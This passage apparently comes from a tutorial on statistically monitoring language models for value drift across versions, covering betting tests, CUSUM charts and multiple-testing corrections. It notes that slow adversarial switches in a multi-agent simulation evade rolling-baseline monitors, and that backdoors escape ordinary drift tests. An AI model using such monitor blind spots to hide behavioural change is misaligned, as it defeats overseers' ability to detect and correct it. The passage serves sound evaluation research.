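| Llama 3 8B vs. checkpoints trained on unsafe answers | 0 | up to 2,000 | almost 80% even for the closest checkpoints |
| Llama 3 8B vs. copies trained on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | up to 4,000 | 100% for all five |
| Llama 3 8B vs. Aya 8B, translation | 0.0072 | 100 | nearly all of 32 |
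| Llama 3 70B vs. Aya 35B, translation | 0.0604 | up to 600 | none of 10 |
| Unchanged Llama, Mistral and Gemma, toxicity | 0 | up to 4,000 | 1, 0 and 0 of 24 |

The test needed fewer prompts the further a checkpoint was from the original model, and a few hundred were often enough. Training on unrelated tasks made Llama more toxic, a side effect a developer would want to know about. The copy trained to explain code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences became more toxic than one trained to refuse less.

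The tolerance in each translation test was the distance between a Llama model with and without worked examples in its prompt. Examples barely helped the small Llama, and Aya was far better, so the test raised an alarm at once. Examples brought the large Llama nearly to Aya's level, so the gap between the two models was within the tolerance, and the test correctly raised no alarm.

When Richter and colleagues compared each of the ten Llama checkpoints with itself, the betting test raised 2 false alarms in 240 runs. They also repeated a classical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every 25 prompts on the unchanged models. It raised 2, 0 and 2 false alarms in 24 runs each, compared with 1, 0 and 0 for the betting test, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. The evidence against repeating classical tests comes instead from the calculations of Armitage and his successors,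 and from results such as Li's.

The tolerance is the weakest part of the method because it is hard to know how much change a given tolerance allows. The distance depends on the network and has to be estimated. For two of the checkpoints, the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used the entire data set. An evaluator who sets the tolerance from a small sample may therefore set it too low and get alarms for changes she meant to accept. For a single value dimension, a tolerance in percentage points, as in the simple bet, is easier to justify. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

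### Betting on several measures, and choosing the next question

Evaluators can also bet on whole distributions of answers, using a kernel as in the maximum mean discrepancy, but they rarely know which kernel will reveal the change. *Betting Across Kernels* (ICML 2026) splits the initial wealth among $K$ kernels, so the best one has to grow $K$ times as much before the total reaches 20. Ten kernels, for example, raise the required log wealth from 3.0 to 5.3. The paper proves that an increase of this order is unavoidable. The test still detects large differences quickly. It distinguished a Claude model from a GPT model after 18 samples, and it took 22 to detect the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 88% of questions correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered 49%.

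Betting also lets the evaluator choose each question based on the answers so far, as people do when they probe a model for weaknesses. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test the claim that a system reaches a minimum accuracy in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor picks a group where she suspects the system falls short, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system will do badly.

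Their real example is a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst of 28 categories. The required accuracy was 83%. Suppose an auditor bets that the true accuracy in the worst category is 63%. A correct answer multiplies her wealth by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76, and a wrong one by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18. If the accuracy is actually 58%, she would need about 18 cases to detect the failure. This fits their simulations, in which an auditor who knew which category was weak could detect the failure in 15 to 25 cases. An automated auditor without this knowledge learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and it detected failures more often than audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

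Zhou, Vossler and colleagues add a second bet, that the auditor's strategy will not find a failure. If that bet wins, the system passes this audit, but a different strategy might still find a failure. In their simulations, audits with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness, because they rarely tested where the weakness was.

Their method compares a system with a fixed standard, but the evaluator can also choose items freely when testing for drift between two versions. If an update has changed nothing, both versions are equally likely to violate on every item, so her choice of items doesn't raise the false alarm rate. An alarm then shows that the versions differ somewhere, but it doesn't measure the average change, because she sought out the worst cases.

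### Why the items must be new

The guarantee depends on step 2, which requires each bet to be fair given everything the bettor has already seen. New items drawn from a large pool for each test meet this requirement, but a fixed set of questions may not.

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 honesty items on both versions. The new version happens to do slightly worse on this selection, and her wealth reaches 5. She then runs the same items again. If the models mostly repeat their answers, her wealth multiplies by about 5 again and reaches 25. She reports that honesty has declined, even though the second run gave her almost no new information.

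Reusing items does not inflate false alarms if the test is only of the claim that the model has not changed at all, and both versions generate new answers each time. To test whether honesty in general has declined, the evaluator should bet once per item, on the average difference between the versions across all answers to that item and its paraphrases.

Li deliberately reuses a fixed set of human-labelled items to find out whether the judge has changed. The judge regularly rescores items from the set, and a betting test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed. The bets are fair because each item is drawn at random from the set and the claim concerns only that set. However, the baseline gap is exact only if the judge gives the same answer the same score every time.

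Sampling error in stored baseline answers can also cause false alarms. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 10%, but by chance only 8% of the 200 answers that the evaluator saved in March were violations. Every later comparison will show a rise of about 2 points. With a well-chosen bet, the test would raise a false alarm after roughly 1,200 new answers, even if the model never changed. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem disappears as the stored sample grows, provided that the choice of bet does not depend on that sample. In their experiments, as few as 30 stored examples were enough to control the average time to a false alarm, which is a looser standard than a 5% limit on ever having one. If the old version is still available, the evaluator can avoid the problem by testing both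 versions on every new item.

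## How is the moment of a change found in a long series of measurements?

A developer who measures a model every week wants to know whether the model changed and, if so, when. The changepoint is when the distribution of the measurements changes. A changepoint monitor updates a running statistic with each new measurement and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold.

Xie argues for monitoring deployed language models this way. Each interaction would receive a score for a property such as refusal behaviour, and an alarm would lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The article reports no experiments, but industry has long used the methods it recommends.

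The betting tests in the last section limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which makes them slow to react after a long quiet period. Changepoint monitors usually limit the rate of false alarms instead. Raising the alarm threshold increases both the average run length, which is the average number of measurements before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the number of measurements between a change and the alarm.

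### The CUSUM chart

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 new honesty questions each week. The model normally gives aligned answers to 90% of them, so the standard error of a weekly rate is 3 points. She wants to detect a fall of 3 points. If $x_t$ is the aligned rate in week $t$, the CUSUM is

$$C_t = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{t-1} + (90 - x_t) - 1.5\bigr),$$

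starting from zero. She raises an alarm when it exceeds 15 points, or five standard errors.

| Week | Aligned rate | 90 − rate − 1.5 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 93% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 87% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 92% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 86% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 88% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 84% | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 89% | −0.5 | 7.0 |
| 11 | 85% | 3.5 | 10.5 |
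| 12 | 87% | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| 13 | 85% | 3.5 | 15.5 (alarm) |

In this invented series, the true rate falls to 87% in week 7, and the alarm comes in week 13. No single week stands out, because even the lowest measured rate is only two standard errors below 90%.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains why the chart subtracts a fixed amount each week and resets at zero. A plain sum of deviations wanders further from zero over time even when nothing has changed. Subtracting 1.5 points each week pulls the sum down unless the rate has fallen, and the reset stops a run of good weeks from hiding a later decline. The best amount to subtract is half the fall the evaluator wants to detect. For a fall of exactly that size, the chart then has the shortest worst-case delay possible for its average run length.

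The chart also dates the change to the first week after the CUSUM was last at zero, which here is week 7. The average rate since then is 86.3%, a little below the true 87%. This average tends to exaggerate the change because the alarm comes sooner when noise shifts the measurements in the same direction as the change.

### Ten weeks or forty-four

The simplest alternative is Walter Shewhart's three-sigma chart, which raises an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard errors from the baseline. In the example, that means a rate below 81% or above 99%. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) lies between the two. With the common weight of 0.2, each new average is

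$$z_t = 0.2\,x_t + 0.8\,z_{t-1},$$

so a measurement counts for less the older it is. On the series above, the EWMA falls to 86.97% in week 13, just past its limit of 87.07%, and gives an alarm in the same week as the CUSUM.

The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares charts that detect both increases and decreases by the average number of measurements each takes before an alarm.

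| True shift (standard errors) | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A CUSUM would take about ten weeks to detect a fall of one standard error, while a three-sigma chart would take about ten months. The CUSUM also has fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart detects very large shifts slightly faster, so quality engineers often run both.

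With an average run length of 465 weeks, false alarms come about nine years apart on average. The intervals are irregular, though, and there is about an 11% chance of a false alarm in the first year. An evaluator who watches only for falls would roughly double the average run length.

The chapter also describes a head start, in which the CUSUM begins at half its threshold instead of at zero. For a shift of one standard error, this shortens the delay from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, and it lowers the average run length only from 465 to 430. Engineers use a head start after restarting a machine, and an evaluator could use one after a release, when a change is most likely.

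All these figures hold only if the evaluator knows the standard error and it stays the same. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM has an average run length of 200, but if the standard deviation of the measurements doubles while their mean stays the same, the average time to an alarm drops to about 15. An evaluator who cut her weekly questions from 100 to 25 without adjusting the chart would cause this drop, because the standard error would double.

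### Adding up every possible starting date

Each weekly rate favours either 87% or 90% as the true rate. With a bell curve for the noise, the factor by which it favours 87% is

$$L_t = e^{(90 - x_t - 1.5)/3}.$$

The 84% in week 9 gives a factor of 4.5. Multiplying the factors for weeks 7 to 13 gives 175, so the data from those weeks are 175 times as probable if the rate fell to 87% in week 7 as they are if it never fell. A CUSUM records only the logarithm of the largest such product over all possible starting weeks.

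The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up the products for all possible starting weeks. Its recursion is

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,L_t, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

In the example, the statistic reaches 182 in week 12 and 588 in week 13. Its threshold is easy to choose, because a threshold of 465 guarantees an average run length of at least 465. The statistic can be understood as the total wealth of a group of bettors, where a new bettor joins every week with a wealth of 1 and bets that the rate has just fallen. If the rate has not fallen, the bets are fair, so the group's total wealth after $t$ weeks is $t$ on average. If the total reached 465 in fewer than 465 weeks on average, the bettors would be making an average profit from fair bets, which is impossible.

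The factors $L_t$ require known distributions before and after the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) replaces them with the returns of any bet that is fair or unfavourable when nothing has changed. An e-detector is a running total whose average, whenever one stops measuring, is at most the average number of measurements so far. Raising an alarm when the total reaches $1/\alpha$ guarantees an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$, even if the measurements are not independent and do not follow a bell curve.

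With the simple bet from the last section, where $v$ is 1 for a violation, the e-detector is

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\left(1 + \tfrac12\,(v_t^{\text{new}} - v_t^{\text{old}})\right).$$

A threshold of 10,000 allows at most one false alarm per 10,000 items on average. Suppose that, from some moment on, the new version alone violates on 10% of items and the old version alone on 2%. A bettor who joined at that moment would need about 345 items to reach the threshold alone, but the alarm comes sooner because the other bettors' wealth also counts toward it. A quiet period doesn't slow this monitor down, but the monitor needs a much higher threshold than the 20 of a single test.

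Shin and colleagues tried their method on eight seasons of games by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose winning margins are hard to model. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, required an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and looked for a rise in the average margin from at most −1 to more than 1. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

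In practice, the evaluator must also estimate what was normal before the change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues do this with stored examples, as the last section described. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers the case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

### Dating a change afterwards

When a series is complete, an evaluator can search all of it for changes at once. Penalised segmentation divides the series into stretches, each with a constant rate. It measures how badly each possible division fits the data, adds a penalty for every change, and picks the division with the lowest total. Without the penalty, the best fit would put a change after nearly every measurement.

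For the 13 weeks above, the misfit is the sum of squared deviations from each stretch's average, divided by the squared standard error. One common penalty is twice the logarithm of the number of measurements, which is 5.1 here.

| Changes | Misfit | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| One, in week 7 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.3 |

The penalties for two changes total 10.3 before any misfit is added, so the method selects one change, in the correct week. But the margin is tiny, and with a 50% larger penalty the method would have reported no change. Detecting the change was easier for the CUSUM, which was given the normal rate of 90%. Thirteen weeks can be divided in 4,096 ways, and the number doubles with each additional week. Algorithms such as PELT, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012, find the best division without trying them all.

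Bayesian online detection, which Adams and MacKay described in 2007, gives the probability that the most recent change happened on each date and updates these probabilities as measurements arrive. The evaluator states in advance how often she expects changes. After each measurement, the method weights two possibilities, that the current stretch has continued or that a new one has begun, by how well each predicted the new value.

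A simplified version needs only the products from the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. If the rate did fall to 87% at some point, and every week was equally likely beforehand, the probability that it fell in a given week is that week's product divided by the total of 588.

| Week of the change | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 6% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 8 | 13% |
| 9 | 11% |
| 10–13 | 7% |

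Week 7 is the best single guess for when the change happened, but it is probably wrong. The probability that the rate has fallen at all depends on how often the evaluator expects changes. It is 93% if she expects one every 50 weeks and 54% if she expects one every 500 weeks.

Collecting more weeks of data does little to narrow down the date, because measurements far from the change look the same whichever week it happened. Asking more questions each week helps more. With 400 questions a week, the same fall would be two standard errors instead of one, and the uncertainty about the date would shrink to roughly a quarter. A release log can also help. If it showed that the developer had updated the model only in weeks 3 and 7, the data would be 14 times as likely if the change happened in week 7 as in week 3.

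### Half a point per update

Suppose each update lowers a model's aligned rate on honesty questions by half a percentage point, so that it falls from 90% to 80% after twenty updates. A developer who compares each version only with the one before will probably not notice. With 200 questions per version, each comparison has a 5.3% chance of reporting a change, against 5% if nothing had changed. Detecting a half-point drop 80% of the time would take about 44,000 questions, using the variances from the earlier worked case. Comparing the twentieth update with the original takes only 200 questions per version for the same power.

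Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may be approved because it is not much worse than the current one, the next because it is not much worse than that, and so on. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software that its maker keeps updating. One simple policy compares each update with the latest approved version, and another compares it with the original. Neither limits the errors that build up over many approvals, and quality regularly declined under such policies. Policies that limited errors across the whole sequence kept the decline small and still approved most of the useful updates.

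Comparing new versions only with the original can miss a decline that follows an improvement. If an early update raises honesty from 90% to 95% and later ones bring it back to 90%, the comparison shows no decline. A developer can guard against this by also comparing new versions with the best version so far.

Some proposed monitoring statistics compare each version only with the previous one. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the share of requests that two consecutive versions handle differently, for example when one answers a request that the earlier one declined. If each of twenty updates changes the outcome for a different 1% of requests, the statistic stays at 1% even though 20% of outcomes have changed by the end. Applying the same formula to the first and last versions would show the full 20%. The hourly monitor that Chauvin and colleagues ran on commercial endpoints compares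 each day with the next, which works for the sudden replacements they were looking for but would miss a gradual shift.

#### Fixed and rolling baselines

A monitor can compare each measurement with a fixed baseline from an early period or with a rolling baseline of the most recent measurements. In the honesty example with weekly updates, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 90% would raise an alarm around the tenth or eleventh update, when the rate had fallen by about 5 points. If the baseline were the average of the previous four weeks, the gap would stay at 1.25 points however far the rate fell. That is less than the 1.5 points the CUSUM subtracts each week, so its running total would never build up.

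*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that a monitor with a rolling baseline has limited time to detect even a sudden change. Once the change has filled the window of recent measurements, the new behaviour is the baseline, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false alarm rate. Switching from a three-sigma chart to a CUSUM doesn't solve this, because the rolling baseline causes the problem.

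They demonstrated the trade-off with five simulated agents, built on GPT-4o-mini, that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms as they learned, while a chart based on the last 200 rounds adapted and raised few alarms.

The researchers then had one agent start giving a planted phrase instead of its real answers, up to 75% of the time. The rolling chart easily detected a switch made over 10 rounds. When the switch took 800 rounds, the chart adapted to it, and the other agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level than after the sudden switch. In 100 repetitions using a simple program in place of the language model, the strictest threshold barely distinguished the slow switch from no switch.

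Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. Their chart tracks behaviour in general, but the dilemma is milder for a single value. Learning new facts shouldn't make a model less honest, so an evaluator has less reason to let the baseline for honesty move. She can keep it fixed unless she reviews an alarm and decides that the new behaviour is acceptable.

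As with stored answers in a betting test, an error in a fixed baseline looks like a lasting change. A baseline estimated from one week of 100 questions would typically be off by one standard error, and the CUSUM would raise a false alarm after about ten weeks. With 400 questions, the typical error is half as large, and the false alarm comes after about 38 weeks. If the original model is still available, the evaluator can again fix this by continuing to test it alongside the current one.

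### When one measurement resembles the next

The run lengths above also assume that the noise in one week is unrelated to the noise in the next. Bourazas considers a CUSUM designed to run for 200 measurements on average before a false alarm. If neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.5, that average falls to 38. With a correlation of −0.5, it rises to 743, but the chart is slow to detect real changes.

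For language models, positive correlation is the more likely problem. The same server may handle several weeks of tests in a row, and Kaplan found differences of up to 3 points between servers. Scores from real conversations also depend on each other. Xie points out that users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and that tools feed their results back into the conversation, so a monitor should look for a change in how each score depends on the past.

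The standard remedy is to predict each measurement from the previous ones, using a model fitted to a period without change, and to run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. This restores the false alarm rate but reduces sensitivity, because after a lasting change the predictions partly follow the new level. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive measurements, a shift of one standard deviation in the measurements becomes a shift of about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors, and the detection delay grows from about 10 measurements to 28. When the noise comes from something both versions share, such as the server, running them side by side removes much of the noise without this loss of sensitivity.

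### A threshold tuned on another model

The right threshold depends on a model's noise, so a threshold that works for one model may fail for another. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to track something like a budget or a warehouse inventory. Every turn had an exact answer, and in some dialogues the questions became harder partway through. The study measures accuracy rather than values, but the statistical problem is the same.

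Şenol developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. They did poorly partly because they averaged 20 turns at a time and ignored the first 20 averages. This meant they could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but in some dialogues the first change came at turn 34.

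A later version used the raw scores and took turns 1 to 30 as its baseline. With thresholds again set on GPT-4o-mini, it detected 14 of 18 changes in Llama and 15 of 18 in Gemma. But it raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 Llama dialogues whose difficulty never changed, compared with none of 12 for GPT-4o-mini. Şenol designed this version after seeing the first results, so its results are weaker evidence than those of the original test.

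Single dialogues also contained too little data. In simulations starting from 80% accuracy, accuracy had to fall by about 50 points for a monitor to detect the drop 80% of the time from one dialogue. Pooling six dialogues at each turn reduced the required drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. The changes in the real dialogues were between 10 and 30 points.

In another part of the experiment, the models saw the whole conversation instead of a correct summary of the current state. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within the first twenty turns, even when the questions never became harder. Changing a monitor's threshold would not help here, because the decline begins before there is a stable period to use as a baseline.

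An evaluator therefore has to set the threshold by running the whole monitor on many series from the same model, recorded while it was not changing. If 12 such series produce no false alarms, the true false alarm rate per series could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 series with no false alarms.

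## How can many values be tested at once without a flood of false alarms?

The monitors in the last section follow one series at a time, but a developer usually wants to know about many values. If she runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level, one for each value dimension, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). If she ships a new version every five hours and runs the tests on each one, she should expect about five false alarms a day.

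Stricter cut-offs prevent a flood of false alarms, but they make real drift harder to detect. How strict they should be depends on which kind of error the tester wants to limit.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the 5% cut-off by the number of tests. With twenty dimensions, the evaluator reports a change on a dimension only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The false-alarm chances for the twenty dimensions then add up to at most 5%, even if the dimensions tend to change together.

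Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and never reports fewer changes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off, and report only the dimensions before it.

The cut-offs can safely rise because only an unchanged dimension can produce a false alarm. Suppose 15 of the 20 dimensions have not changed. The method can pass at most five others before it reaches the first of these, so the cut-off for that first one is at most 0.05/15. The chance that any of the 15 has a p-value that small is at most 5%, so the chance of any false alarm is also at most 5%.

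### Benjamini-Hochberg

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the changes reported. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a method for limiting it in 1995. The method sorts the $m$ p-values, one for each dimension, from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with a cut-off of $0.05k/m$. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its cut-off and reports a change in that dimension and in every dimension with a smaller p-value.

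The next table applies all three methods to twenty invented p-values. It leaves out twelve of them (0.09, 0.14, 0.21, 0.27, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.96).

| Dimension | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | All three |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.0011 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | All three |
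| Honesty | 0.0027 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Acceptance of oversight | 0.0065 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Flattery | 0.0130 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Privacy | 0.0145 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Fairness | 0.0310 | 0.0036 | 0.0175 | None |
| Political neutrality | 0.0440 | 0.0038 | 0.0200 | None |

The evaluator would report all eight without correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm and six with Benjamini-Hochberg. Flattery misses its own cut-off, but Benjamini-Hochberg includes it because privacy, further down the list, meets its cut-off.

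*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) explains the reasoning behind these cut-offs. If the evaluator reports every change with a p-value up to 0.0145, chance alone should produce at most 20 × 0.0145 = 0.29 false alarms. She reports six changes, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.29/6, or 4.8%. Adding fairness to the list would raise it to 8.9%. Benjamini-Hochberg gives the longest list for which this estimate is at most 5%.

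When nothing has changed, every reported change is a false alarm, so Benjamini-Hochberg also limits the chance of reporting anything to 5%. When many dimensions have changed, it hardly reduces power. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrected 63 tests together on a mathematics benchmark. Depending on the model, 84% to 90% were significant both before correction and after Benjamini-Hochberg, compared with 65% to 84% after Holm. When the evidence is weaker, the conclusion can depend on the method. In *ProactBench* (2026), three of the six correlations between one new measure and established benchmarks remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, and none did under Holm.

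Benjamini-Hochberg has the weakness that the result for one dimension depends on which others the evaluator includes. Suppose she adds twenty measures of writing style, all of which have obviously changed. The cut-off for fairness rises from 0.0175 to 0.034, and she now reports a change in fairness on the same evidence. With Holm, she would still report the same three values.

### When dimensions change together

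Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when the noise in different dimensions is correlated. This happens when a judge scores each answer on several dimensions at once, so that one odd answer affects several scores. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's permutation method, from 1993, takes the correlation into account:

1. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new", keeping all the scores for each item together.
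2. Compute the p-values for all twenty dimensions and record the smallest.
3. Repeat several thousand times. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of the recorded minimums reach or fall below.

If the test results for twenty dimensions all have a correlation of 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.0037 instead of 0.0025. At a correlation of 0.8 it is about 0.008, which is high enough for the evaluator in the example to also report the change in acceptance of oversight. But if each dimension has its own items, as in Kaplan's experiments, the noise is nearly independent and the method raises the cut-off only slightly.

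Methods of the Westfall-Young type also help when some dimensions have too little data. A paired permutation test with three items can't give a p-value below 0.25, so it can't cause a false alarm, yet Bonferroni and Holm still count it among the tests they correct for. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026), a study of the world's languages, describes this problem for language families with only a few members and points to such a method as a remedy.

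Small samples can make a correction impossible to pass. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* gives a case with 50 variables and six samples per group, where even the most extreme result has a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.108. A paired permutation test on twenty value dimensions needs at least ten items per dimension to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. Too few shuffles can cause the same problem. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested 100 scales of increasingly desirable outcomes to see whether an outcome's position predicted how often a model chose it. They used 200 shuffles per scale, which can't give a p-value below 1/201 if the real arrangement counts as one of the shuffles. Bonferroni over 100 tests requires 0.0005, so no scale could have passed. With Benjamini-Hochberg, about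 95% did.

Correlation can also undermine Benjamini-Hochberg, whose guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Under other kinds of dependence, the false discovery rate can exceed its target by a factor of roughly $\log m$, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that dividing every cut-off by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$ makes the method safe under any dependence. For twenty dimensions the divisor is 3.6, and the method then flags only self-interest and refusals. Holm is also safe under any dependence and flags three changes on the same data, so it is the better choice here.

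### Halting a release or starting an investigation

If an alarm automatically halts a release, even one false alarm causes a needless delay, so the evaluator should control the family-wise error rate. If alarms only tell a team which transcripts to read first, she can control the false discovery rate instead. At a rate of 10%, about one in ten of the reported changes will be false on average, and the team will find more of the real changes than it would under family-wise control. The share of false changes in any one report can be much higher, especially if the report contains only two or three changes.

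Some missed changes are worse than others, so an evaluator may want unequal Bonferroni cut-offs, which are allowed as long as they add up to 0.05. An evaluator who is most worried about refusals could give that dimension a cut-off of 0.02 and each of the other nineteen about 0.0016.

She also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reports Holm's correction for three groupings of its tests. One result, with a p-value of 0.0059, is significant after correction when the group includes only the main hypotheses, but not when it includes every contrast in the paper. The paper uses the narrower group because the wider one contains robustness checks and a repeat of an existing test. That argument is reasonable, but it is more convincing when the evaluator chooses the group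 before seeing the results.

### The price in data

In the sample-size formula, a stricter cut-off changes only the multiplier for the false alarm rate. At 80% power, the number of items per dimension grows by a factor of

$$\frac{(3.02 + 0.84)^2}{(1.96 + 0.84)^2} \approx 1.9$$

for Bonferroni over twenty dimensions, and about 2.4 for 100 dimensions. In the earlier worked case, detecting a 3-point drift with five answers per item took 384 items. With twenty dimensions it takes 731 items for each. If the evaluator keeps 384, her power falls from 80% to 41%, or she has to settle for detecting drifts of about 4.1 points.

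Correcting for multiple tests reduces sensitivity less than spreading a fixed number of items over more dimensions. Dividing 384 items among twenty dimensions raises the minimum detectable drift from 3 points to about 13 even without a correction, and to about 18 with one.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method has no single multiplier for the number of items it needs, because its cut-off depends on the data, as *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* explains for brain imaging. It needs about 1.3 times as many items as an uncorrected test if half of the dimensions have changed, and about 1.75 times as many if only a tenth have changed.

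*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports how much sensitivity was lost by correcting for multiple tests. The researchers had 37 language models fill in a workplace psychology questionnaire in the role of 100 real employees. Comparing every pair of models takes 666 tests. Without correction, they could detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations 80% of the time. With the strictest Holm cut-off, the smallest difference they could detect that reliably rose to 0.48, and matching the original sensitivity would have taken almost three times as many respondents. They also tested the effect of changing one detail in the employees' profiles, such as gender or education, and the corrected limit for these tests was 0.50. The effect of education was above this limit, at 0.59, but the effect of gender was only 0.12, too small to detect reliably even without a correction.

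Comparing several versions of a model also multiplies the tests, since six versions form 15 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fits one mixed-effects model to all versions at once, which gives the same results as Miller's paired method when there are only two. He compares six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that claims about which model ranks higher need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

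An evaluator who can't add the extra items can limit test conclusions to comparisons with adequate power. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) calculates the power of each comparison at Holm's cut-off. Where power is below 80%, the study reports only the estimate and its interval.

### Testing in a planned order

An evaluator who sets priorities in advance can avoid the correction. In a fixed-sequence test, the evaluator ranks the dimensions before seeing the data, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that shows no significant change. A false alarm can occur only if the test wrongly flags the first unchanged dimension in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

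Suppose she ranks refusals first, then oversight, honesty, privacy and political neutrality, followed by a dimension with a p-value of 0.21. She reports the first five, including political neutrality, which none of the earlier methods reported. But if self-interest comes later in her ranking, she never tests it, even though it has the strongest evidence. Ordered testing therefore suits cases where she has good reason to expect certain values to change first. It can also work with very little data. In simulations with 50 variables and four to six samples per group, the same study of small samples found that a procedure that orders its tests using the data did better than Holm or a permutation method.

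Hierarchical testing tests groups of dimensions before individual ones. An evaluator could sort twenty dimensions into five groups of four and test the average change in each group at a significance level of 0.05 × 4/20, or 0.01. She tests a group's four members, each at 0.0025, only if the group shows a significant change. The family-wise error rate for groups and members together stays at or below 5%.

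Testing the group's average first helps when several related values drift slightly. If each of four dimensions has fallen by 1.9 standard errors, none has a p-value below 0.05 individually. Their average has fallen by 3.8 of its own standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.0001. The evaluator can then report that at least one value in the group has changed, but not which one. But averaging can hide a single large change, as in Kaplan's preliminary run over seven dimensions. If one dimension falls by 3.2 standard errors and the others stay the same, the group's p-value is 0.11, so she never tests that dimension individually, although she would have reported it using a Bonferroni correction. An omnibus test can also serve as the first stage.

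### Updates without end

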